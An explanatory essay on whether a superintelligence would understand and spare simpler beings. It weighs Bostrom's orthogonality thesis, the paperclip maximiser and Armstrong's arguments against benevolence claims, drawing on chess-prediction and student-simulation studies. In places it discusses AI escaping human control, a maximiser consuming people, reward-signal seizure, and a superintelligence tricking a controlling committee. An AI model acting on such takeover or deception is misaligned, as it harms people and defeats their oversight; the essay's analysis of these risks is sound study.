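# Would a superintelligence understand simpler beings and spare them?

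## The claim and the steps it depends on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The worry about what such a mind would do is much older than the definition. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) traces one half of the modern argument that AI could wipe out humanity back to that remark.

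A common reply to the worry is that appetite falls, rather than rises, with intelligence. On this view, bacteria consume whatever is in reach because they are simple. A mind far above the human level would understand simpler beings far better than humans do, would find them interesting or worth protecting, and so would leave them alone. A "simpler being" here is any being with far less cognitive capacity than the one considering it, such as an ant or a bacterium to a human, and perhaps a human to a superintelligence.

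The bacterium in this argument is a figure of speech more than a piece of microbiology. A colony in a dish of broth takes up sugar and divides until the sugar runs out or its own waste stops it. Nothing in the colony considers whether to go on, no amount of growth counts as enough, and it makes no difference what the sugar was part of. The image packs together consumption without reflection, without limit and without regard for the thing consumed. (Real bacteria are less crude. *There is only one goal or drive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a simple one runs hundreds of chemical reactions, often in feedback loops that let it respond flexibly to changing conditions.)

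As a series of steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A more intelligent mind understands simpler beings better than a less intelligent mind does.
2. Such understanding brings care for those beings, or at least curiosity about them.
3. A mind with that care or curiosity would not destroy them for resources.
4. So a superintelligence would not behave like a bacterium.

The argument gets most of its appeal from the example of humans. A grazing cow swallows beetles without noticing them, but humans study insects, and some take care not to harm them. Jain monks and nuns sweep the ground in front of them to avoid treading on insects. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, the philosopher David Pearce asks whether posthumans might stand to humans as humans stand to small insects, and whether the right ideal for them would be a kind of "super-Jainism". He ultimately answers yes. He holds that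 a God-like superintelligence would impartially weigh every possible first-person perspective, including the bumblebee's, which is about the strongest form of the claim. For Pearce, understanding a creature includes taking up its point of view, and a mind that did so for every creature could hardly treat any of them as raw material.

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), Pearce grants that a malevolent or callously indifferent superintelligence does not seem incoherent at first sight. He also denies that impartial benevolence would favour humans in particular, and doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on walking the Earth in their current form. This limits how much comfort humans can take from step 4, because a superintelligence might care about every bee and still have plans for humanity that most humans would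 resist.

Writers on both sides tend to ask whether superintelligence "entails" or "implies" benevolence, but a single coherent counterexample would defeat a claim that strong. It is more useful to claim only that each step probably holds. If someone gives each of the three premises an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Premises that each seem quite safe can therefore leave the whole argument doubtful. The conclusion itself is at least 51 per cent likely on these numbers, and could be more likely, because a superintelligence might spare simpler beings for some other reason.

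### Who holds the view

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected the arguments people give for not worrying about advanced AI, and "Superintelligence is Benevolence" has its own entry among the ethical objections. The version he describes starts from history. As humans advanced culturally and intellectually they also became less violent and more inclusive, and some people extend the line to machines. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey under the same main title, found a whole family of related views:

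- Greater intelligence brings better moral knowledge, and better moral knowledge brings better conduct.
- Compassion comes naturally to a sufficiently vast intelligence.
- A superintelligence would see little value in squabbling with humans and, apart from a fascination with life on Earth, would go off to explore the universe.
- Space holds so much matter and energy that a superintelligence would have no need of Earth's.
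- Machines would feel towards their makers something like what grown children feel towards their parents.
- A superintelligence would want to preserve human diversity, roughly as a zoo does.

These arguments do not all depend on the same premises. The first two depend on the step from understanding to care. The arguments about fascination and the zoo depend on curiosity, a motive that the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also appeal to. The argument about space requires only easy alternatives to eating simpler beings, not any understanding of them. Gratitude, if it worked, would protect humans but not ants. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, offers another variant, in which a wise superintelligence would preserve humanity "not from sentiment but from objective recognition of value" because humanity can bring new kinds of mind into existence.

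Both surveys are good evidence that people hold the view and weaker evidence that it is mistaken. Yampolskiy states that he would gain from the growth of AI safety as a field, and the 2023 survey sorts opinions by the kind of error its authors think each one commits. The 2023 survey's main reply to the benevolence view is that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal) "directly" demonstrates that the view is false. But the thesis is nearly the same as the denial of the benevolence view, so someone who holds that view will want to see the argument for the thesis first. The survey's observation that high intelligence doesn't guarantee morality in humans is a stronger reply, though it only counts against the claim that a superintelligence would be certain to be moral.

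*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Lincoln Cannon, 2010) reports a talk in which Joshua Fox separated "instrumental" benevolence from "axiomatic" benevolence. Instrumental benevolence is the kind people often show because others can watch, punish and reward them. Fox argued that humans may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence. The argument therefore excludes instrumental benevolence, and the care in step 2 has to hold even when the simpler being has nothing to threaten or offer.

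### The shorter route to the same conclusion

Someone can reject the first three premises and still believe the fourth. On this view, the urge to consume belongs to living things and has nothing to do with intelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist Steven Pinker: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bacteria and humans both descend from long lines of organisms that took what they could get, and a machine does not. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that humans evolved the desire to control resources because it helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines.

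The standard objection is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a machine with almost any goal would have a use for resources, whether or not it was ever alive. Even if this objection fails, the two routes are hard to reconcile. The longer one assumes that intelligence changes what a mind wants, while the shorter one assumes that it doesn't, so that a machine has only the motives its makers put there. Pinker's remark counts equally against spontaneous greed and spontaneous kindness. A person could consistently hold that machines start without appetites and develop compassion as they learn, but would need to explain why learning produces compassion and never appetites.

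### Two senses of "intelligence"

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but people with all sorts of aims do it because the trouble they would face otherwise would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

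Instrumental intelligence is skill at predicting the world and finding means to given ends, whatever the ends are. This is what Bostrom means by "intelligence" in that paper, and it is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. The strongest chess engines beat every human, so at chess they are more intelligent than any grandmaster in the instrumental sense. But a grandmaster playing a seven-year-old who is close to tears may quietly leave a rook undefended. Most people would call that wise, and many would call it the more intelligent thing to do. An engine that picks moves for their chance of winning will take the child's rook. Giving the engine an excellent model of children's minds would not obviously help, because its only goal would still be winning, and it would use the model to find the openings that children handle worst.

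Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Offered a choice between agony next Tuesday and a pinprick next Wednesday, he picks the agony. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be a superb planner. He may well fall short of being "rational" or "wise" in some richer sense, but that is a different quality from the one that makes an agent effective.

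Bostrom's definitions leave it unclear which of the two a superintelligence would have more of. His earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence outdoes the best human brains, and his later phrase "virtually all domains of interest" seems to include ethics as well. Müller and Cannon (2021) base a critique on this ambiguity in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the usual argument for catastrophe needs "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in the claim that AI will escape human control, and merely instrumental intelligence in the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

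Their example is a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. They point out that people who worry about AI readily suppose it might realize that it can win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why the same machine would never conclude that killing all humans is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. It seems arbitrary to assume that its reasoning would stop just short of ethics.

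Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad. But greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept some propositions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", then the proposition that killing everyone is bad is false whenever the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged, and a very intelligent machine will see that. This answer works if "bad" means bad by the machine's own goal. A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, will reject that definition. Häggström recognizes this and takes up moral realism as a separate problem.

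The same test exposes a gap in the reassuring argument. If "intelligent" includes wisdom, the step from understanding to care is easy, perhaps true by definition, but nobody has shown that the powerful machines engineers might build will be intelligent in that sense. If it means instrumentally intelligent, the argument does cover the machines people worry about, but the step to care needs separate support. Fox and Carl Shulman's *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010) and M. R. Waser's *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence* (2011), both in Yampolskiy's bibliography, show how easily the two sides can argue about different things, since both titles could be true.

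Morari, who defends the optimistic view in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, denies that he has chosen a definition of intelligence to suit his conclusion. He says he is only completing the definition the pessimists already use, since a machine able to outcompete all of humanity would have to master every domain. That may be true, but a purely instrumental intelligence could still master ethics as a subject, to the point of predicting exactly what a moral philosopher or a jury will conclude. Müller and Cannon criticize the pessimists' argument, but they accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design it or use it badly.

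### The paperclip maximiser

The standard counterexample to the wise and gentle superintelligence is a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits the idea to Bostrom in 2003. With roughly human abilities, the machine might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them. It would also work on improving its own intelligence, because a more capable machine makes more paperclips. In the thought experiment, it eventually turns the entire world into paperclips, including people. Paperclips stand for any goal that humans would find nearly worthless. Bostrom's other examples are counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

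The machine in the story is a maximiser, an agent that always prefers more of what it values. Many other goals can be completed, such as collecting one of each stamp in a series. The Alignment Forum entry on the idea stresses that the story requires neither malice nor incompetent engineering. People die in it because the machine can use the resources they depend on, or the people themselves. *But why would the AI kill us?* repeats the explanation given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

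A thought experiment like this describes a mind that seems possible, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one. Bostrom argued in 2012 that simple goals like these would be easier to give a machine than human-like values, but he wrote before engineers began training large systems on vast amounts of human writing, so his remark is a poor guide to which motives are easy to produce now.

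The paperclip maximiser, though, shows a difficulty with the optimistic argument. A bacterium consumes without reflection, limit or regard for others, and the argument depends on intelligence changing all three together. The maximiser reflects a great deal. It plans over centuries and could predict what a person will do next better than that person's friends could. Yet it still consumes without limit or regard for others. A superintelligence could therefore differ from a bacterium in almost every way that interests a biologist or a philosopher and still use up nearly everything around it.

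## Whether a more intelligent mind understands simpler things better

The paperclip maximiser can predict people superbly only because the thought experiment stipulates that it can. The first premise of the reassuring argument is that, for minds in general, more intelligence brings a better understanding of simpler beings. "Understanding" can mean several things, and it is possible to have one kind without another. A beekeeper may be able to tell from the sound of a hive that it will soon swarm without knowing much about a bee's nervous system, while a physiologist who knows that nervous system in great detail may be hopeless at predicting when a hive will swarm. Neither knows what it is like to be a bee, if it is like anything.

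Understanding a being can mean predicting what it will do, explaining how it works, or grasping how things are from its point of view. A more intelligent mind might understand simpler beings better in one of these senses but not in another.

### The case for the premise

Comparing humans with bacteria makes it seem obvious that a more intelligent mind understands simpler things better. Humans can grow bacteria, kill them, and read and rewrite their genomes, while bacteria know nothing about humans. The review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes a whole-cell simulation of a stripped-down bacterium called syn3A, made by Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues. The model starts from images of the cell's geometry, includes a nearly complete network of its metabolism, and follows the changing concentrations of its molecules through a cell cycle. Its results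 generally matched experimental findings.

There is also a general argument that a mind with far more memory and computing power than another system has room for a detailed model of that system, while the smaller system has no room for an equally detailed model of the mind. But a mind with room for a model may never build it. Humans had roughly their present brains for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone knew that bacteria existed. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek discovered them in the 1670s, when lenses had become good enough for him to see them in water.

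### Predicting weaker chess players

Chess engines are a good test of prediction because websites record the moves of human players at every level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) took positions from games on one such site, Lichess, and measured how often a program's preferred move was the one the human had played. Stockfish, the computer chess champion at the time, matched the human move in 33 to 41 per cent of positions. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched it in at most 46 per cent.

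The researchers then trained a neural network of the same kind as Leela's to predict the next move in human games. They made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow band of ratings. At their best, these networks, called Maia, correctly predicted 51 to 53 per cent of moves, and each was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Looking ahead through possible continuations, which Leela relies on for its strength, made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

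These numbers don't show that skill gets in the way of prediction. Among versions of Stockfish limited to different search depths, the strongest was the best at predicting players of almost every standard, even quite weak ones. The strongest version of Leela also predicted people much better than the weakest (46 per cent against 26). Weak players often find good moves, so a program that finds the same moves will predict those correctly. Changing what the network learned from helped more than making it stronger. Even the Maia trained on the highest band scored 46 per cent when predicting players in the lowest, as good as Leela's best result.

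The comparison is also a little unfair to the engines. Stockfish outputs the move it rates as best, and the experiment treats that move as a prediction of what a person would play. A superintelligence trying to predict a person would hardly do so by working out what it would do itself. The chess result is evidence against the idea that a stronger player automatically understands weaker ones, but it isn't evidence that a strong system couldn't learn to predict them if given the task.

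Later programs have got better at the task. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network, trained on 169 million games, that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, Maia-3, which reached an accuracy of 57.1 per cent, compared with 52.0 for Maia-2 and 51.6 for the original Maia on the same test. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same basic design on games that Leela had played against itself, and an engine using that network beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design therefore produced both a good model of people and a very strong player, depending on the games it learned from and the target its makers set.

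Competence gained elsewhere can still reduce the amount of data a system needs about any one subject. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on human-like game playing, summarises two attempts to predict the moves of individual players. The earlier one trained Maia further on a single person's games. It needed at least 5,000 games to gain 4 or 5 percentage points in accuracy, and it didn't work with about 1,000. A later system, Maia4All, started from the profiles of prototype players and needed only about 20 games. This supports the premise, because a superintelligence that already understood people in general might need to see very little of a particular person.

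However, predicting a weak player's moves is not the same as explaining them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside Maia-2 when it is set to play like a beginner. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at its lowest skill setting but finds the best move at its highest. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts from the network's internal state, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the beginner and expert settings. Retraining only the network's final layer raised its success at finding the best move in the lowest rating band from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent, so the information needed for a better move was present even when the network blundered.

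This is about as literal an example as one could ask for of a larger model containing a smaller one. But the imitation beginner probably goes wrong for a different reason from the real one. A real beginner often blunders because they haven't noticed the threat, whereas Maia-2 registers the threat and outputs the beginner's move anyway. (Nobody has run the same probes on beginners' brains, which may also register threats that their owners fail to act on.)

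### Explaining a worm and a bacterium

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists have had its full wiring diagram since 1986, when White and colleagues published the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal's nervous system (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*).

The wiring diagram alone doesn't show how the worm's neurons respond, as Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2013) pointed out in *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations*. Standard models of neurons didn't seem to fit either, because experiments had consistently failed to find classical electrical spikes in the worm's neurons. By 2022 most simulations still combined the accurate wiring diagram with neurons that all had the same properties, although real worm neurons behave in many different ways. *Systematic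 generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* attributes this to a lack of measurements for most of the neurons. Nobody had yet determined how much detail a simulation needs to reproduce the worm's behaviour when Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), in *c302*, built software that generates models of its nervous system at several levels of detail for this reason.

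*Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system*, published in January 2023, describes one of the more detailed models, which has all 302 neurons and 6,702 synapses. Its builders tested it on four scenarios: crawling forward, crawling forward after the removal of either of two types of neuron, and nictation, in which a worm stands on its tail and waves. They stimulated the relevant input neurons and counted a behaviour as reproduced if most of the neurons associated with it became strongly active. This is real progress, but it falls well short of a simulated worm that behaves as a living one would in any situation.

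The minimal bacterium is simpler still, and biologists chose its parts themselves. They started with a synthetic bacterium of 901 genes and took out most of what it could grow without, which left 473 genes in the 2016 version, syn3.0. They had found out which genes the cell needed, but *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that at the time they could give no completely specific function for 149 of them, about 31 per cent. For 79 of those, they couldn't name even a broad category.

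Ten years later, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, put the share of genes with unknown functions at about 15 per cent. The fall from 31 per cent makes progress look faster than it was, because the original 149 included many genes whose general type biologists already knew. Mushegian and colleagues examined 56 proteins that still had no informative description and found computational leads for 16, which laboratories have yet to test. Some of the leads are puzzling. Two genes that the cell apparently needs resemble inactive-looking forms of bacterial toxin genes, although the cell lives in a rich broth with no parasites to fight.

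Biologists could predict a good deal about the syn3A cell before they could fully explain it. A simulation of the cell reproduced experiments while 30 of its essential genes had no known function. The review that describes the simulation also reports that researchers have annotated all 452 of the cell's protein-coding genes, but an annotation can be a guess. When Mushegian and colleagues compared earlier attempts to assign functions to the hard cases, they found only three proteins for which more than one attempt had proposed one.

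A superintelligence might not get stuck where humans did in studying the worm and the bacterium, since it might design better instruments or learn more from each experiment. But much of the difficulty was missing measurements, and a superintelligence couldn't get those by thinking harder about a wiring diagram.

### Seeing a problem as a beginner sees it

Part of understanding someone's point of view is knowing what they find hard and what they are likely to miss. Experts are often bad at this, a problem psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Pamela Hinds, for example, reported in 1999 that experts misjudged how novices would perform. Researchers can now test whether the same thing happens with language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

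In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 language models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how hard students would find them. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge tests of English reading, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT. The researchers compared each model's order of difficulty with the order from real students' results, using rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

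The average score was 0.28. Some of the smallest models came close to zero, so ability did help up to a point. Near the top the pattern broke down, with GPT-5 at 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Advanced models tended to rate questions as easier than students had found them, and they agreed with one another more than with the students. Part of the trouble may lie in how the researchers asked. When they had each model also answer as a weak, an average and a strong student and then averaged the estimates, GPT-5 rose to 0.47 and GPT-4.1 to 0.51. That is better, but still a long way from a good teacher's feel for a class, if a good teacher's feel is what one imagines it to be. (The study didn't test any teachers.)

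A second experiment gives the premise more support. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied language models that play schoolchildren so that teachers can practise teaching. A simulated child with a fixed misunderstanding about subtraction should keep it throughout the lesson, but the simulations often showed knowledge the child wasn't supposed to have. The researchers recreated situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had lapsed this way and tested five model configurations in them. More capable models generally lapsed less often. Extra reasoning helped less, as GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort lapsed slightly less on isolated questions but slightly more in the middle of a conversation.

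Conversation was hard for most of the models. In the subtraction lessons, GPT-5.3-chat repeated its lapse 61.7 per cent of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70 to 90 per cent of the time when also given the preceding lesson. Every test case began as a failure by GPT-5.3-chat, which puts that model at a disadvantage in comparisons with the others. Xu and colleagues call the study exploratory and claim no causal relationship.

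So better models seem to be somewhat better at playing a beginner, but not reliably. A broadly capable model struggles to act like someone who knows only part of a subject because its own ability keeps showing through, a difficulty that researchers on simulated students call the "competence paradox". *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes specifying in advance what the simulated student knows, but offers no experiments. *StudentSim* (2026) reviews studies in which simulated students differed from real ones in the problems they solved and the errors they made. Teachers also found them overly attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. *StudentSim* trains each simulator on the records of one real student, much like the approach that worked in chess.

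A simulator could reproduce every mistake a child makes without capturing what it is like to be that child. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers an AI that is vastly more intelligent than humans but lacks first-person experience of being human, and perhaps of being anything. He compares it to the colour scientist in a well-known thought experiment, who has spent her whole life in black-and-white surroundings. She may know all the science of colour and still not know what it is like to see red. If some facts about a being can be known only by having its experiences, greater intelligence alone won't reveal them. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist, and experiments with chess programs or simulated children won't settle the matter. Whether understanding another's pain would move a mind to help is a separate question.

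### What understanding takes besides intelligence

To understand a being, a mind needs data about it, a reason to study it, and the capacity to make sense of the data. Skill at something else provides at most the capacity. Leela's network could have learned to predict human players' moves, but its makers gave it no human games to learn from. The biologists studying the worm had plenty of reason to do so but lacked measurements.

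A more intelligent mind may not understand simpler things better, because it may have no reason to learn about them. This is easy to overlook because most people who write about ants and bacteria find them interesting. A builder about to lay a car park could learn a great deal from entomologists about the ants on the site, but doesn't ask because nothing they said would change where the car park goes. A lack of intelligence doesn't seem to be the cause, since a more intelligent builder might design a better car park and still know just as little about the ants.

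A mind's reason for studying something also shapes what it learns. A pest controller who wants to poison an ant nest may learn exactly how the ants find food and carry it back. This is real understanding, because it lets the controller predict what the ants will do and perhaps explain it, but the optimistic argument depends on a different kind of understanding.

One reply is that a superintelligence could study simpler beings so easily that the slightest reason would be enough. It might, for example, be able to work out everything about an ant colony in a second. That seems plausible for creatures it has already observed closely, but less so when learning more would take new instruments or years of watching a living animal. A superintelligence would also have many other things to study, so whether it studied ants would depend on how valuable that knowledge was to its own goals.

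### Options the simpler being cannot conceive of

A superintelligence with the data and a reason to study some simpler being might learn everything there is to know about it and still be unable to work out what that being would want. Conitzer gives an argument for this in a chapter mainly about how weaker beings could direct a stronger one. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants themselves conceive of it, and tells the story through short memoirs by the humans.

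In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never develop a theory of infectious disease, and they carry on with their tasks when the ants start dying in large numbers. In the next, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the nests. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Tighter rules cause other problems. In one memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse.

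By the last memoir, humans have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council has decided, controversially, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand such options would have to be a different sort of creature. The Council could instead give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that would largely be its own idea of what is good for ants.

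The humans on the Council have studied ants very carefully, but human science has opened up options for which ants have no concepts. Even a perfect description of what ants want would not cover those options. Greater intelligence would improve the Council's model of an ant, but it would also make this problem worse in one respect, by adding more questions on which the ant has no view.

This matters more for running the ants' affairs than for sparing them. Ants defend their nests, and people don't need a council to know that pouring concrete over a nest harms the ants inside. The analogy may also exaggerate the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Humans have language, and with enough time and help they might come to understand their choices well enough to have a say. Conitzer takes this possibility seriously but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies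 beyond human understanding. He points to quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century.

A weaker form of the first premise holds. A more intelligent mind can learn to predict and explain simpler beings better than a less intelligent one could, if it has the data and some reason to look, and it may also get closer to their point of view. But its intelligence does not ensure that it will gain this understanding.

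## Whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal

Even if a superintelligence understood ants and people superbly, how it treated them would still depend on what it wanted. The argument that it would spare them because it understood them therefore depends on intelligence having some influence on goals. The orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason for thinking that it need not have any.

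In 2012 Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that, in principle, a mind of almost any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal".

The "more or less" allows for a few unusual exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to the agent's decision-making, which may take some intelligence. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions involves ethics. Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal could still be very hard in practice.

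### Four claims under one name

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least four claims:

- The possibility claim: a highly intelligent mind with almost any final goal could exist.
- The practical claim: people could actually build such a mind, whatever goal they picked.
- The no-correlation claim: among the minds people do build, knowing how intelligent one is tells you nothing about what it wants.
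- The fixed-goal claim: a mind's final goals stay the same as it becomes more intelligent.

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Someone can accept it and still reject further claims, such as that intelligence has no bearing on which goals a mind is likely to have. Similarly, nothing in logic or biology rules out a jockey who is six and a half feet tall, but height still affects who becomes a jockey.

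*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for worrying about AI often rests on this mistake. It accepts Bostrom's arguments as a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but objects that people then treat them as evidence that hostile AI is likely. The word "orthogonality" may add to the confusion. The post reports that popular answers on a statistics website explain "orthogonal" as "not correlated", which would turn the possibility claim into the no-correlation claim.

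Critics sometimes conflate the claims too. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* opens with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis can't regard education as a way to make people morally better. That is a problem for someone who thinks knowledge and goodness are unrelated in people, but not for someone who only thinks a person can be both learned and wicked.

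If the possibility claim is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But a weaker version of the reassuring argument could still hold, in which intelligence makes kindness likely. Ruling that out requires the no-correlation claim, which is much harder to defend.

### Why such minds seem possible

The oldest support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Believing there is a beetle under your boot makes you step aside only if you don't want to crush it. If Hume was right, a mind can't acquire a new final goal just by learning more facts, because learning a fact changes what it does only if the fact bears on something it already wants.

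Many philosophers disagree with Hume, and Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true without him. An agent might have some standing desire strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs supplied. It might be extremely intelligent and never arrive at the beliefs that are supposed to motivate by themselves. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing much like human beliefs and desires, and still steer the world effectively towards some outcome. (Whether there are moral truths that would move any mind able to grasp them is a separate dispute.)

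Yudkowsky has a more everyday argument, which Jessica Taylor quotes in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), an essay critical of his conclusion. If aliens offered to pay people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. They would predict how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same thinking, so wanting something pointless doesn't seem to make a mind any worse at getting it.

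AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent developed by Marcus Hutter, makes the same point more exactly. The agent receives observations and numerical rewards from its surroundings and chooses actions in response. It considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has seen so far, treats each program as a possible world, and gives shorter programs more weight. Then it picks the plan with the highest expected reward. Leaving out some details, the rule is

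$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(q,\pi)$$

Here π is a complete plan for responding to whatever happens, q is one of the programs that fit the evidence, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and R(q,π) is the total reward the plan would collect in the world q describes. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The formula doesn't depend on what the reward is for, so AIXI would pursue paperclips or healthy ant colonies with equal skill if someone rewarded it for them.

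One weakness is that no computer could carry out AIXI's calculation, and even the versions that a computer could run in principle would need impractically large amounts of computing power. Another is that AIXI pursues the reward signal, not the paperclips. If it could control the signal, it would get more reward by setting the signal to its maximum than by making anything. AIXI therefore shows that extreme intelligence can go with any reward signal, which isn't quite the same as any goal about the world.

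### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal, though he concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent might, for example, want to prove a mathematical statement constructed so that a more intelligent version of itself couldn't prove it. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. His argument starts from theoretical agents like AIXI and tries to work down to machines that people might build.

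He begins by asking whether such agents could exist in the real universe, regardless of who made them. For any goal G, he imagines an AIXI-like designer that has unlimited resources and wants G. It tries to design a machine that obeys the laws of physics and pursues G as well as possible. If it can succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the designer itself is impossible.

Someone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goal G, a designer trying to build a capable agent with that goal must fail. They also have to say that a human society would fail even with a million years, huge resources and every reason to try, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such an agent. Armstrong also addresses the worry that no decent person would want to help. A powerful being might threaten to destroy everyone unless they designed the agent, and truthfully promise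 never to switch it on. None of this is a proof, because a determined opponent could accept all of these consequences, though there are many of them.

Armstrong then asks what goals people could give a machine of roughly human ability, assuming they can build one. Some designs contain an explicit utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which a designer could replace with another. Neural networks have no rule that is as easy to replace, so for them Armstrong argues from the variety of human goals, citing saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He thinks that engineers able to build a human-level AI could build one with a goal similar to any that a person has had, most obviously by copying that person's brain.

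To get beyond the human range of goals, Armstrong imagines someone with a gun to their head. They may put all their ability into filling in forms or assembling cars, although they care only about not getting shot, and the gun doesn't make them any less clever. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the captive into a single program, which would then work towards whatever the gunman part could measure. This seems reasonable for a captive of ordinary ability, but one far cleverer than the gunman would look for a way to take the gun, so the trick becomes less reliable as intelligence rises. Armstrong admits a similar limit to using a committee of human-level AIs to control a superintelligence, which works only if the superintelligence can't trick or seduce the committee.

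At the superhuman level, he separates two ways of denying the thesis. "Incompleteness" is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence" is the claim that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. Superintelligence guarantees kindness only if convergence is true and all the goals in that set are kind.

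Armstrong finds convergence very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. For example, a gang building an AI to commit crimes would presumably take precautions against its developing a conscience. He also asks why minds that lost their intended goals should all adopt the same new ones. He admits that his reasoning works less well against incompleteness, since some goals might be possible in theory but not in practice.

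Probably his best argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, such as what would happen if someone took a certain action. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the Oracle about the consequences of each available action and choose whichever served G best. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. So anyone who thinks a superintelligence can't have goal G has to think that nobody could ever build the Oracle.

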